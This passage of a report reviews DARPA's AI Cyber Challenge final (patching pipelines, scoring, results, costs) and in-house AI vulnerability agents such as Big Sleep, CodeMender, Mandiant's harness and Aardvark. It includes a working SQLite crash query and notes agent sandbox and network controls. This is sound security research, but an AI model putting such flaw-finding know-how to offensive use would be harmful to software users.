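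For more mundane reasons, systems missed or discarded some flaws that plain fuzzing could find. The video decoder dav1d had an integer overflow, in which a calculation produces a number too large for the space reserved for it. AddressSanitizer does not check for integer overflows, and only Buttercup handled this one successfully. In shadowsocks-libev, five flaws were on different lines of the same function, and systems that grouped crashes by function counted them as one. In systemd, which manages services on many Linux computers, one flaw caused a crash only the second time the program processed the input. The organisers ran each input 100 times by default, but systems that tested it once discarded a valid PoV.

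### The patch loop

According to *A Systematic Study of LLM-Based Architectures for Automated Patching* (2026), a patching component in the Java tasks about a code change received the full source code, the change that introduced the flaw, the PoV and an environment to run it in, the harness's source code, and scripts for testing the program's normal functions. It had to produce a list of lines to add and remove.

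All seven systems followed roughly the same procedure:

1. Work out the root cause. Four systems had a separate component for this, and the others left it to the agent that wrote the patch. A crash report shows where the program failed, but the mistake may be in a different function or file.
2. Generate a patch. The model receives the sanitizer's report and can search the source code. Some systems also gave it information from a debugger or advice on the type of flaw.
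3. Build the program with the patch applied.
4. Rerun the PoV to see whether the crash is gone.
5. Run the project's own tests. BugBuster skipped this step.
6. Remove duplicates and submit.

If a patch failed to build, did not stop the crash or broke a test, the model received information about the failure and tried again. Five systems also asked a model to review its failed attempts before it wrote the next patch. Buttercup had a separate agent for this, which analysed what had gone wrong at each step.

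The loop can be slow because every attempt requires a new build. A Wireshark build took up to eight minutes, and Atlantis allowed 30 minutes for each flaw so it could handle dozens of challenges at once. An Atlantis patching agent could patch one Wireshark flaw when Zhang and colleagues ran the agent separately, but in the final the builds used up most of its time. Atlantis and Artiphishell shortened later builds by saving the parts that had not changed.

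One flaw can cause many crashes, so a system that submitted a patch for every PoV would have repaired the same flaw repeatedly and lost points. Atlantis, Buttercup, Artiphishell and BugBuster calculated the smallest set of patches that would stop all known crashes. Artiphishell waited at least an hour before submitting, in case it found a better combination. Atlantis accepted the first patch that passed its checks, whichever agent had written it.

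RoboDuck, FuzzingBrain and Lacrosse also wrote patches for suspected flaws without a PoV. This makes sense if a flaw is obvious in the code but difficult to trigger. However, the system has no crash to repeat, so it cannot check whether the patch stops one. All three limited the number of these patches and delayed them. RoboDuck waited at least 45 minutes and considered how well its earlier patches had done, FuzzingBrain waited until half the time had passed, and Lacrosse waited until 30 minutes before the deadline.

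### Patches that pass the checks but are wrong

Zhang and colleagues tested how reliable automatic checks are by giving the planted flaws, under laboratory conditions, to two patching agents, Claude Code (Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent) and MultiRetrieval (one of the agents in Atlantis).

Claude Code produced 53 patches that passed all the automatic checks, but human reviewers judged 20 of them wrong. MultiRetrieval produced 57 such patches, and the reviewers rejected 26. This left Claude Code with correct patches for 33 of the 63 flaws and MultiRetrieval with 31. Most of the correct patches were standard repairs, such as adding a length check where the sanitizer had reported an overflow.

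The reviewers came from the researchers' own group, and a member of Team Atlanta checked the agents' patches by hand. The results show no sign that this favoured the team's own agent, MultiRetrieval, which had the higher error rate.

The systemd flaw from earlier shows several ways to get a patch wrong. It is a double free, meaning the program gives the same block of memory back to the system twice. The mistake is in a function that manages memory. One faulty patch cleared the leftover pointer at a place where the program called this function, which stopped the crash but left the function dangerous for any other code that used it. Another removed an instruction to free memory, which prevented the double free but made the program leak memory. At least one competing system found the correct fix.

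Whether a system detects an ineffective patch also depends on how it reruns the PoV. With this flaw, the program crashed only the second time it processed the input, so a system that ran the input once would have detected no crash even if its patch did nothing.

Other patches made the program work incorrectly. In libavif, a library for AVIF images, one patch removed the crash but produced wrong colours at the edges of pictures. In Commons Compress, a Java library for archives such as ZIP files, a patch rewrote the links between files when it should only have checked that they stayed inside the permitted folder. The projects' tests missed both errors. For some flaws that made a program loop forever, the agents limited the number of repetitions without fixing the cause.

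Sometimes the agents did not know enough about the software. For example, Wireshark reads packets that include their own length, and it also calculates lengths that it has verified. Some patches used the wrong one. The photo site's caption reader had a similar mistake, but here the mistake was in the patch itself.

The competition organisers tested each patch against every team's PoVs, so a patch that stopped every crash its own system had found could still fail on another system's input. The table shows how often the submitted patches were correct, excluding duplicates. It also lists the checks each system ran before submission, other than building the program and running the project's tests.

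| System | PoVs rerun before submission | Other checks | Patches counted | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atlantis | All | Review by a model | 37 | 83.8% |
| Buttercup | Up to 15 per sanitizer | None | 24 | 79.2% |
| RoboDuck | All | None | 63 | 31.7% |
| FuzzingBrain | Up to 5 | Review by a model and 25 seconds of fuzzing, only for patches without a PoV | 60 | 23.3% |
| Artiphishell | Up to 20 per flaw | Review by a model and five minutes of fuzzing | 11 | 100% |
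| BugBuster | All | None; also skipped the project's tests | 4 | 75.0% |
| Lacrosse | One | None | 3 | 33.3% |

Artiphishell's perfect score is less impressive because it is based on only eleven patches. Zhang and colleagues attribute the score partly to strict filtering, including the five minutes of fuzzing after each repair, and partly to which flaws the system happened to patch. BugBuster and Lacrosse submitted too few patches for their percentages to mean much.

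RoboDuck and FuzzingBrain had low scores mainly because they submitted bursts of wrong patches on one or two challenges. The researchers suspect the systems generated many patches in parallel without removing enough duplicates. If a model misdiagnoses a flaw, it can produce several different-looking patches with the same mistake, and each one counts as an error. This explanation comes partly from a team with an interest in it, because a member of the FuzzingBrain team analysed the inaccurate submissions for the study.

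Weaker sorting of patches could also explain the low accuracy. Only the three least accurate systems wrote patches without a PoV, and only the other four calculated a minimal set of patches. With just seven systems, these percentages can't show whether the missing proof or the weaker sorting lowered accuracy more, and the study does not report how many of the wrong patches lacked a PoV.

Four of the seven systems had a lower error rate than either laboratory agent, but the figures are only roughly comparable. The organisers scored everything the competition systems submitted, whereas human reviewers assessed laboratory patches that had already passed the automatic checks. A competition patch that produced slightly wrong colours might have counted as correct if no test checked the colours.

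The competing systems correctly patched 16 flaws that neither laboratory agent could repair, and the laboratory agents patched nine that none of the competing systems did. Zhang and colleagues attribute those nine failures to missing PoVs, lack of time and system crashes, since most of the finalists had patching agents of comparable ability. Several teams found some of the seven flaws planted in Apache POI, a Java library for Microsoft Office files, but none repaired any of them, and the laboratory agents produced valid patches for only three.

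## What the competition final measured and what it found

The scored round of the final lasted 142.7 hours and had 48 scored challenges based on 24 open-source projects. The challenges contained 63 flaws known to the organisers, 40 in C and 23 in Java. Most were planted, but Zhang and colleagues report that a few were real zero-days discovered while the organisers were preparing the challenges. Some challenges had no planted flaw, so a system could earn discovery points there only by finding a zero-day. The organisers also gave the systems 13 vulnerability reports to judge, eight correct and five false.

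### The scoring formula

DARPA gave points for four kinds of submission:

- a PoV, worth up to 2 points for each distinct flaw
- a patch, worth up to 6 points
- a correct verdict on one of the organisers' vulnerability reports, worth up to 1 point
- a bundle, which links a PoV, a patch or a report that concern the same flaw, worth up to 7 points

PoVs, patches and verdicts lost value as time passed. The organisers multiplied each one by a factor that fell steadily from 1 at the start to 0.5 at the deadline:

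```
time factor = 0.5 + time remaining / (2 × total time)
```

The clock for a PoV or a patch started when the challenge opened, while the clock for a verdict started when the organisers sent out the report.

A bundle of a PoV and a patch earned half their combined value. Also linking one of the organisers' reports added as many as 3 points. If any of the links was wrong, the system lost points for the bundle instead.

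The organisers then added up the points for each challenge and multiplied the total by an accuracy multiplier:

```
accuracy multiplier = 1 − (1 − r)^4
r = accurate submissions / (accurate + inaccurate submissions)
```

Because of the fourth power, the multiplier reduces scores only slightly until most submissions are wrong. A system with 90% accuracy on a challenge lost almost nothing, one with 50% lost about 6%, and one with 20% would have lost 41%. DARPA wanted to discourage brute-force guessing, and Zhang and colleagues write that the organisers also wanted to allow experiments.

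A duplicate PoV did not affect accuracy. Neither did a patch that built correctly but failed the functional tests, because developers routinely revise patches after a failed test. A duplicate patch, however, counted as inaccurate.

Suppose a CRS submits a working PoV halfway through a challenge. The time factor is 0.75, so the PoV earns 1.5 points. Three-quarters of the way through, the CRS submits a working patch, which earns 6 × 0.625 = 3.75 points. It links the PoV and patch in a correct bundle, which earns half of their combined 5.25 points, or 2.625. The total is 7.875. The CRS also submitted a PoV that did not reproduce and a duplicate patch, so three of its five submissions are accurate. The accuracy multiplier is 1 − 0.4^4 = 0.9744, and the final score for the challenge is 7.67.

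The two bad submissions lowered the score by only 0.2 points. A wrong bundle would have lowered it far more. If the patch had repaired a different flaw from the one in the PoV, the CRS would have lost 2.625 points instead of gaining them, its accuracy would have dropped to two in five, and its score would have been 2.28.

Zhang and colleagues count 91 correct bundles out of 99, and seven of the eight failures happened because the patch did not work. A system that writes a patch for a particular PoV has already matched the two, so bundles were more a 50% bonus for having both a PoV and a working patch than a test of a separate skill. Bundles earned Team Atlanta over a third of its points.

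### Why reliability decided the ranking

The breakdown below comes from the slides that Carney, the competition's programme manager, presented in *Announcing the Winners of DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*. The four middle columns show points before the accuracy penalty.

| Team | PoVs | Patches | Report verdicts | Bundles | Accuracy penalty | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | 79.7 | 171.1 | 6.0 | 136.4 | −0.4 | 392.8 |
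| Trail of Bits | 52.5 | 101.2 | 1.0 | 65.3 | −0.6 | 219.4 |
| Theori | 58.1 | 110.3 | 5.0 | 53.6 | −16.3 | 210.7 |
| Fuzzing Brain | 54.8 | 77.6 | 6.5 | 28.3 | −13.5 | 153.7 |
| Shellphish | 47.9 | 54.3 | 8.5 | 25.3 | −0.1 | 135.9 |
| 42-b3yond-6ug | 70.4 | 14.2 | 9.8 | 11.0 | −0.3 | 105.0 |
| Lacrosse | 1.7 | 5.4 | 0.0 | 3.6 | −1.1 | 9.6 |

Team Atlanta won with nearly 80% more points than Trail of Bits. Its score was still far below the 756 points a system would have earned by instantly proving, patching and bundling all 63 planted flaws, even without the reports or any zero-days.

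The accuracy penalty decided second place. Theori had 227 points before the penalty and Trail of Bits had 220, but Theori's many wrong patches left it 8.7 points behind. That gap, worth $1.5 million in prize money, was smaller than the 12 points available for immediately proving, patching and bundling a single flaw.

Breakdowns mattered much more. Two strong systems, Buttercup and RoboDuck, stopped partway through the round. Zhang and colleagues think the most likely trigger was a Wireshark challenge in the third phase, whose compiled files took up about a terabyte of disk space. RoboDuck may also have failed to clean up after earlier challenges, since it was still making model calls for first-phase challenges during the third phase, according to its telemetry. These explanations are hypotheses because the logs are incomplete.

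Lacrosse's own review found that the machine scheduling its work had run out of memory and could not recover. Before that, the system had submitted more than 1,200 PoVs, all for the same flaw. Shellphish had set its model budget incorrectly. 42-b3yond-6ug's BugBuster proved 41 distinct flaws, two fewer than Team Atlanta's Atlantis, but it lost most of its patch points to a bug in its submission code, and the team finished sixth. Even Atlantis did no work on the seven planted flaws in the Apache POI challenges, though it kept reporting that it was running.

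Atlantis gained most of its lead in the last five phases. Plain fuzzing could find many of the flaws in those phases, including most of those in Wireshark, so scoring on them mainly required a system that was still running. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system could have finished in the top three with just parallel fuzzing and a basic patching agent, if it had applied them reliably. They base this on laboratory runs that handled one flaw or harness at a time. Nobody has run such a system under competition conditions, where it would have to handle the disk and memory problems that stopped the others.

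A high score is therefore good evidence that a design works, but a low score may reflect an outage as easily as a weakness in finding or repairing flaws. The final also had only one scored round, so nobody knows how much the ranking would change if the same systems competed again.

### How many flaws the systems found

DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025), the official results announcement, reports that the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. Published percentages differ because DARPA later corrected the number of planted flaws. At the award ceremony in August 2025, Carney said there were 70, which meant the systems had found 77% and patched 61%. Press reports, including CyberScoop's *DARPA’s AI Cyber Challenge reveals winning models for automated vulnerability discovery*, repeated these percentages. According to an editor's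 note now on the announcement, the competition administrator reviewed the total and settled on 63. The number found did not change, so the correct figures are 86% found and 68% patched.

The corrected announcement still contains the misleading claim that the systems patched 68% of the vulnerabilities they had identified. They patched 43, which is 80% of the 54 they found and 68% of all the planted flaws.

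Zhang and colleagues list all 63 flaws individually, and their results fit the corrected figures of 54 found and 43 repaired. The two laboratory patching agents repaired 36 flaws between them. The competing systems failed to repair nine of those but repaired 16 that the agents did not, for a total of 43. If the competing systems found 54 flaws, they missed nine, which would be the seven that plain fuzzing also missed and two that it could find.

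These percentages combine the results of all seven systems. Atlantis had the most correct PoVs, 43, but some may have been for zero-days rather than planted flaws, so the best single system proved at most 68% of the planted flaws. A user running just one of these systems can expect results closer to 68% than to 86%, and only if the system keeps running.

DARPA also reported that the systems had analysed more than 54 million lines of code. This figure almost certainly includes the same code several times. The 24 scored projects total about 9.6 million lines, and Wireshark, which accounts for about half of those, was the basis for seven challenges.

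The systems were much less impressive at judging whether the organisers' vulnerability reports were correct. BugBuster got 10 of the 13 right and Artiphishell got nine, but a system that called every report correct would have got eight. Atlantis, Buttercup and FuzzingBrain approved a report only if they found supporting evidence, usually a matching PoV of their own. They never called a report false, so they could not score on the five false ones, and Atlantis approved two of those. Thirteen reports are too few to tell whether any system could reliably spot a false report.

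### Zero-days

In August 2025, DARPA announced that the systems had found 18 zero-days, six in C code and 12 in Java. The maintainers of one C project had found and patched one of the six C flaws in parallel. The systems patched 11 of the Java flaws, three of them without a proof of vulnerability (PoV), but none of the C flaws.

Zhang and colleagues later counted 25 zero-days, ten in C and 15 in Java, across ten projects. The systems had patched 12 of the 25. Zhang and colleagues do not explain why their count differs from DARPA's. DARPA was still reporting the flaws to the maintainers when it announced its figures, so later analysis of the submissions may have raised the count. The newer figure is probably better, since it comes with a list of the individual flaws.

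All seven teams found at least one zero-day, which is important evidence that the systems could do more than recognise flaws written for a contest. But the number of flaws is a poor measure of how dangerous they were. Only two of the ten C flaws were buffer overflows, one in curl and one in Wireshark. Four were integer overflows, and the others were a memory leak, an invalid memory access and two cases where the program aborted. Most of the Java flaws made the program run out of memory or nest so many function calls that it crashed. An attacker might use such a flaw to take a service offline. The study does not assess whether any of the 25 flaws was exploitable.

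### Compared with the semifinal

In the August 2024 semifinal, the systems found 22 of 59 planted flaws (37%) and patched 15 (25%), according to Carney. They also found one real bug, the SQLite flaw that led Big Sleep's developers to that project. The average time to patch fell from two hours in the semifinal to 45 minutes in the final. This average covers only submitted patches, so it leaves out the flaws the systems never repaired.

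The improvement from the semifinal to the final is large, but several things changed at once. The models were a year newer, the teams had another year to work, and each system could use far more computing power. The final also used 24 projects instead of five, with different flaws, some of which the organisers deliberately made easy to find.

In the semifinal, a system could score for a patch only if it had first proved the flaw itself, which held back systems that were better at patching flaws than at finding them. The final dropped this requirement but tested patches more strictly, using every team's PoVs.

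However, the semifinal total combined the results of up to 42 teams, while the final total covered only seven. More systems should find more flaws, so in this respect the comparison understates the progress. The systems did best on C code in the semifinal, but DARPA reports similar success rates for C and Java in the final.

### What the results cost

DARPA announced an average cost of about $152 per "competition task" and compared it with bug bounties, the rewards that companies pay outsiders for reporting flaws, which can range from hundreds to hundreds of thousands of dollars. Carney defines the figure as the cost of one successful PoV, patch, report verdict or bundle, which is not the same as the cost of finding and fixing a flaw. A single flaw could produce several successes for each system, and all seven systems could succeed on the same flaw.

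The figure is also hard to reproduce. Carney gives total spending as $359,000, including $82,000 on language models. At $152 per success, that total would imply about 2,360 successes. But Zhang and colleagues report accuracy rates that imply only about 430 correct submissions, excluding duplicates, or roughly $830 each. DARPA may have counted duplicate PoVs, since Lacrosse alone submitted over 1,200 for one flaw. Or it may have counted only the spending on models, which would imply about 540 successes. Neither the slides nor the announcement shows the calculation.

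The $359,000 works out to about $6,650 for each distinct planted flaw found and $8,350 for each one patched. Including the 25 zero-days lowers the cost per flaw found to about $4,500. A single user would pay less per flaw, because seven systems were searching the same code and often found the same flaws.

The next table therefore shows each team separately, using Zhang and colleagues' figures for spending and accuracy. Their spending total is about $355,000, slightly lower than Carney's. Each cost column divides a team's entire spending by one kind of result, so the two columns should not be added.

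| Team | Spending | Share of $135,000 budget | Correct PoVs | Correct patches | Spending per PoV | Spending per patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team Atlanta | $103,300 | 77% | 43 | 31 | $2,400 | $3,300 |
| Trail of Bits | $39,600 | 29% | 28 | 19 | $1,400 | $2,100 |
| Theori | $31,800 | 24% | 34 | 20 | $900 | $1,600 |
| Fuzzing Brain | $75,400 | 56% | 28 | 14 | $2,700 | $5,400 |
| Shellphish | $57,800 | 43% | 28 | 11 | $2,100 | $5,300 |
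| 42-b3yond-6ug | $39,800 | 29% | 41 | 3 | $1,000 | $13,300 |
| Lacrosse | $7,800 | 6% | 1 | 1 | $7,800 | $7,800 |

Theori's and Trail of Bits' costs look low partly because their systems stopped working. A crashed system makes few model calls and misses the later challenges, where it might have had to spend more on each flaw. Zhang and colleagues note that spending on models closely tracked the final ranking, but outages could explain part of this. The pattern therefore doesn't show that a team could have placed higher simply by spending more on models.

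Together, the teams spent only 38% of the money available. Even Team Atlanta left 13% of its cloud budget and 41% of its model budget unspent, so a shortage of money is unlikely to explain many of the missed flaws.

None of these figures includes the cost of building the systems or preparing the challenges. Teams of specialists worked on the systems for up to two years, and DARPA (2025) put the competition's total prize money at more than $29 million. The comparison with bug bounties is also weak. A bounty hunter has to choose what to examine and how to test it, often in a product already in use, whereas the organisers gave the competing systems prepared code, build tools and harnesses.

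### What the test left out

The harnesses were probably the biggest help. The 24 projects had 301 between them, and each one showed where input entered the program and roughly what form it took. In ordinary security work, someone has to find a promising entry point and write a harness for it first. DARPA included five challenges without harnesses but did not score them.

Every system also had the full source code, which an attacker targeting commercial software often lacks.

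DARPA counted only flaws that could cause a crash through one of the harnesses. This made scoring objective but excluded many serious vulnerabilities. For example, a website that lets one customer open another customer's invoices may never crash. The crash also did not have to be dangerous, as long as the fault was in the project's code and not in the harness.

Flaws were also unusually common, with at least one in most challenges, and the systems' builders knew the organisers had planted them. Most code changes in a real project introduce no vulnerability, so a system that raises the same number of false alarms per change would have a much lower share of correct findings there. The accuracy rates from the final may not carry over to everyday use.

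DARPA's final tested how well systems could find and repair flaws in prepared source code. Systems did not have to write an exploit, take control of a machine, steal data or get past the defences of a finished product. There was no network to break into and no defender to avoid, and systems did not have to link several flaws together to reach a goal. The results therefore do not directly measure these other skills.

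## Big Sleep and other developers' in-house vulnerability agents

The finalists in DARPA's competition searched code that contained planted flaws, and the organisers checked every submission. AI developers have also built agents for their own security work that search software already in use. Nobody planted the flaws these agents find, so each find is better evidence of practical value than a point in a competition. But no independent body counts the flaws they miss, and nearly everything known about the agents comes from the companies that built them.

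### How Naptime and Big Sleep work

Google has published the most detail, beginning with Naptime in June 2024. Its designers copied the way Project Zero's own researchers work. The model receives a program with its source code, and then alternates between reasoning and using a tool. Glazunov and Brand describe four tools:

- a code browser, which shows the source of a function or variable and lists the places where the program uses it
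- a Python tool, with which the model runs scripts in a sandbox to do calculations or build a complicated input
- a debugger, which runs the program on an input, pauses it at chosen points and shows the values in memory
- a reporter, with which the model announces success or gives up

The researchers compile the program with AddressSanitizer, which makes it crash on memory errors that would otherwise go unnoticed. When the model reports success, a separate component called the controller checks whether the program crashed or met another condition set by the task. The model therefore can't succeed by describing a flaw that doesn't exist. The check works only for flaws with a clear test, so it would miss the flaw in the invoice website described earlier.

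Glazunov and Brand hoped that a model would weigh several theories about a program in one run. This proved very inefficient, so they started many independent runs and used the controller to identify the successful ones. On the overflow tests from Meta's benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.71 with one run to 1.00 with ten, with each run limited to 16 steps.

The prompt also affected scores. Meta's original prompt did not mention that the model had to exploit a vulnerability, and Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small Google model, scored only 0.26 in twenty runs. When the researchers added one sentence explaining this, it scored up to 0.72. A low score on such a test can easily reflect the prompt or the tools more than the model's ability.

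People choose the program, prepare the build and write the instructions. The model then works alone, and people handle its output. Glazunov and Brand mention a sandbox only for the Python tool. They call the whole environment self-contained but do not describe network restrictions or explain where the debugger runs the target program.

Google's Project Zero wrote that tools like Naptime needed substantial progress before they could affect a security researcher's daily work. Four months later, Naptime's successor, Big Sleep, found a flaw in SQLite.

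### The first SQLite find

Big Sleep's developers had it search SQLite for flaws similar to ones already fixed, a method called variant analysis, rather than search from scratch. Google Project Zero (2024) gives two reasons. Attackers kept exploiting variants of patched flaws, so fuzzing was evidently not catching them. A known flaw also gives the model a concrete theory to start from, which suited the models of the time better than an open-ended search.

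The team collected recent changes to SQLite's code and removed the trivial ones by hand. It gave the agent each change with the developer's description of it, and asked for related problems in the current version. The successful run used Gemini 1.5 Pro and went roughly as follows:

1. The agent read a large change to the way SQLite handles search conditions on virtual tables, whose contents a program computes on demand. It guessed that SQLite might still mishandle some of these conditions.
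2. It adapted a test that the developers had supplied with the change. The test failed to run because it needed an extension missing from the team's build.
3. The agent searched the source code for virtual tables that were available and chose `generate_series`, which produces a sequence of numbers.
4. It wrote queries that put conditions on this table, and the program crashed. The flaw was a slightly different one from the one it had been looking for.
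5. It then worked out the cause and wrote a short query to trigger the flaw deliberately:

```
SELECT * FROM generate_series(1,10,1) WHERE ROWID = 1;
```

SQLite numbers each column and uses the special value −1 for the row ID. The function that handles conditions on `generate_series` did not account for this value. It subtracted 1 from the column number to get an index into a small array, so a condition on the row ID would have given index −2 and caused a write to memory in front of the array.

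In the team's build, an assertion stopped the program before that happened. The agent had therefore triggered only a failed assertion, the same kind of crash that had let models pass Meta's tests without reaching the intended flaw. But release versions of SQLite leave the assertion out, and when Project Zero tested such a build, the write damaged a pointer that the program used right afterwards. The team judged this probably exploitable but did not publish an exploit.

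Project Zero reported the flaw in early October 2024. SQLite's developers fixed it the same day, before it had appeared in an official release, so no users were at risk.

The gaps in SQLite's fuzzing harnesses explain why nobody had found the flaw earlier, but not why the team's own fuzzing failed. Its starting inputs already contained the words `generate_series` and `rowid`, and adding them to the fuzzer's dictionary, a list of fragments to insert into inputs, did not help enough. Project Zero concluded that a fuzzer would find the flaw quickly only if it started from a query very close to one that triggers it. A condition on an ordinary column probably reaches most of the same code as a condition on the row ID, so tracking which code each input reaches does little to steer the fuzzer towards the row ID.

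The team compared Big Sleep with AFL, a general-purpose fuzzer poorly suited to SQL because most random changes to a query produce invalid syntax. It thought a fuzzer built specifically for the target would probably be at least as effective as Big Sleep. The experiment showed that a 2024 model with four tools could find an exploitable flaw in heavily tested software. Its success rate is unknown because Project Zero did not say how many code changes it tried or how many runs failed.

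### CVE-2025-6965

In July 2025, Google announced that it had found another flaw in SQLite, listed as CVE-2025-6965 in a public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote that the company believed this was the first time an AI agent had directly foiled an attempt to exploit a vulnerability.

A Google spokesperson told The Record (*Google says ‘Big Sleep’ AI tool found bug hackers planned to use*) that the company's threat intelligence group had found traces of attackers preparing to use a zero-day but could not immediately tell which flaw it was. The group passed its limited clues to colleagues, who used Big Sleep to isolate the vulnerability.

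Google has not published the clues. Joyce (2025), who heads the threat intelligence group, wrote in *Cloud CISO Perspectives* that a person doing Big Sleep's job would have had to go through two versions of the source code to find the vulnerability. This suggests that the agent compared two versions, which would have narrowed the search a great deal, but Joyce does not say so directly. It is also unclear whether the clues named SQLite.

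According to SecurityWeek's *Google Says AI Agent Thwarted Exploitation of Critical Vulnerability*, an SQLite query with more aggregate terms, such as sums or averages, than available columns could corrupt memory. SQLite's developers fixed the flaw in version 3.50.2 in late June 2025. Google refused to give SecurityWeek further technical details or to tell The Record who the attackers were.

Outsiders can therefore confirm that the flaw existed and that SQLite's developers fixed it, but they must rely on Google for the claim that attackers knew about it and were about to use it. SecurityWeek found no reports of anyone exploiting a SQLite flaw in a real attack, and the US government's incomplete list of exploited vulnerabilities contained none. This is consistent with Google's account of an attack stopped in time, but also with the attack having been less imminent than Google thought.

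The case is good evidence that an agent can help analysts identify a specific flaw from vague clues under time pressure. It is weaker evidence than the 2024 find that an agent can discover flaws independently, because nobody outside Google knows how much of the searching the analysts had already done.

### Google's Chrome agent

By 2026, Google was running several agents on Chrome, its web browser. *Stronger with every update* (2026), a post by the Chrome security team, reports that Big Sleep found bugs in Chrome's JavaScript engine and graphics code in 2025. In early 2026, the team built a new scaffold around Gemini to search the rest of the browser.

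Its best-known find was a Chrome flaw that had been in the code for more than 13 years. Chrome displays web pages in a restricted process called a renderer, so that a malicious page cannot reach the rest of the computer. An attacker who had already taken over a renderer by some other means could have used the flaw to trick the browser into reading local files. SecurityWeek identifies the flaw as CVE-2026-3545, with a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

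The team later extended the scaffold so that the agent can use different models, including open-weight ones, and consult a database of Chrome's past vulnerabilities and code changes. They also added a separate "critic" agent, which reads files written by developers to explain which parts of the program trust each other. The team repeats the search over the same code because a model may find something the second time that it missed the first.

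The Chrome agent also differs from Naptime in how it confirms that a flaw is real. It reads the source code "strictly at rest", without running the browser. Another automated system then removes duplicate reports, tests reproducible flaws on the affected versions of Chrome and sends each remaining report to a developer. For most vulnerabilities, other agents draft several possible fixes, choose between them and write tests, and then a developer reviews the result.

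Google describes the scanning agent's isolation in more detail than it described Big Sleep's in any earlier post. The machines have no general internet access. A dedicated setup intercepts every network request and checks the program that made it and its destination against an allowlist. The subagents have strict limits on changing the local system and on opening files outside the designated source directories.

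Unlike DARPA's published rules for the AIxCC final, this clearly describes a technical barrier. But Google does not list the permitted destinations or cite any outside test of the barrier. It describes these controls for its internal scans and does not specify whether they also cover the machines that reproduce flaws and test repairs, which have to run the browser, sometimes with an input designed to break it.

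Chrome 149 and 150 together contained fixes for 1,072 security bugs, more than the previous 23 major versions combined. Google does not say how many of these bugs its own agents found. Outside researchers were also sending in far more reports, and by March 2026 Google had already received more than in all of 2025. The number of fixes is therefore better evidence of how fast Google can now repair Chrome than of how well any one agent finds bugs in it.

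Every 24 hours, Big Sleep and CodeMender, Google's patching agent, examine all changes to Chrome's code. Google reports that this stopped more than 20 vulnerabilities, one of them critical, from reaching users in May 2026, but it does not say how many each agent caught. The Chrome team still relies on fuzzing, which it finds especially effective for flaws that involve distant parts of the browser or a combination of seemingly unrelated operations.

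### CodeMender

Google DeepMind introduced CodeMender in October 2025 because it expected that people alone would find it increasingly hard to keep up with the flaws that agents such as Big Sleep discover. CodeMender uses Gemini models designed for long reasoning, together with a debugger, a code browser, fuzzers and several program-analysis tools. *Introducing CodeMender* (Popa and Flynn, 2025) describes a case in which the crash report showed a write past the end of a block of memory, but the mistake was in how the program kept track of nested XML elements. The final patch changed only a few lines.

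Besides checking that each patch stops the crash, CodeMender runs tests and uses another model to look for unintended changes in behaviour by comparing the old and new code. If a check fails, the agent revises the patch.

Popa and Flynn also used CodeMender on code with no known flaw. In libwebp, an image library, it added annotations that make the compiler insert bounds checks. Attackers had used an overflow in libwebp to break into iPhones a few years earlier, and Popa and Flynn state that the annotations would have made that flaw unexploitable. Such a change can block many undiscovered overflows at once.

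In its first six months, CodeMender contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects, some as large as 4.5 million lines of code. Google researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it, a sensible precaution given that human reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' laboratory tests rejected more than a third of the patches that had passed every automatic check. Acceptance by a project's maintainers is some of the better outside evidence available for any of these agents. But Popa and Flynn do not report how many patches Google's reviewers or the maintainers turned down, so the 72 fixes don't give a success rate. They also don't describe the environment in which CodeMender runs.

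Google has since turned CodeMender into a commercial product. Google Cloud's *Protect codebases at machine speed* now describes it as an agent that finds flaws as well as repairing them, and simulates exploits to confirm the flaws are real.

### Mandiant's harness

Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, built an agent called the Agentic Vulnerability Discovery Harness (AVDH) to help its consultants examine companies' private software, often after a break-in. "Harness" here means the scaffold around the models, not a fuzzing harness. Of all these systems, AVDH has the most elaborate published division of labour.

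Google Cloud's *Staying Ahead of Adversarial AI Through Agentic Source Code Review* (2026) describes a process in which several agents first work out what the software does and who should have access to which parts. A consultant must approve this description before the search continues. A small, cheap model then lists every place where outside input enters the program, and other agents gather the relevant code for each one.

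Two more agents look for vulnerabilities. One checks whether people can reach functions they should not have permission to use, and the other traces outside input through the program to see whether it reaches a dangerous operation. They produce many guesses, and a consultant sets how confident the system must be to keep one. Several validating agents assess each remaining guess at a raised "temperature", which makes their answers more varied. A final agent weighs their assessments.

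This design can find the missing permission check on the invoice website, but its automatic verification is much weaker than checking for a crash. Several copies of a model may make the same mistake, however much their answers vary. Mandiant's consultants therefore try to reproduce the attack for every confirmed finding and discard the findings for which they can't.

Mandiant had used the system for ten months when it published the account in August 2026. During one investigation into stolen source code, the system found more than 100 genuine critical vulnerabilities in two days. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* repeats the figure but attributes it to Mandiant. Outsiders cannot check the figure because the code belonged to a private company. The system's finds in public software had led to 12 CVE numbers, and about a dozen more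 were still going through disclosure.

The consultants also use the system when a client hires them to attack its network. In one exercise, it quickly found a flaw in a web application that let them run their own code on the server, which gave them their first foothold. The same search therefore worked for an attack with little change, although people carried out the break-in. Google Cloud does not describe any isolation for the agents, even though they handle clients' confidential code.

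### Aardvark and Codex Security

OpenAI's agent began as Aardvark, which the company offered to a small group of testers in October 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing Aardvark* explains that the agent doesn't use fuzzing. It reads a project's code, writes a description of the threats the project likely faces, and then watches for new changes. If it suspects a vulnerability, it tries to trigger the flaw in a sandbox. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, then drafts a repair for a person to review. *Aardvark*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, adds that the agent ran on GPT-5 and searched a project's older changes.

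TechRadar's *OpenAI wants your next security researcher to be a bot* reports that Aardvark had a 92% success rate in OpenAI's tests on code with known vulnerabilities. Such a test measures how many flaws an agent misses, but users also need to know how many false alarms it raises. Models may also remember well-known flaws in public code, so Mandiant built its own vulnerable programs for testing.

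OpenAI renamed the agent Codex Security and released it more widely in March 2026. In the previous 30 days of testing, it had scanned more than 1.2 million code changes and reported 792 critical and 10,561 high-severity findings, according to The Hacker News (2026). That is about one serious finding per hundred changes. The Decoder put the number of CVEs at 14, in projects including OpenSSH, which administrators use to log in to remote computers.

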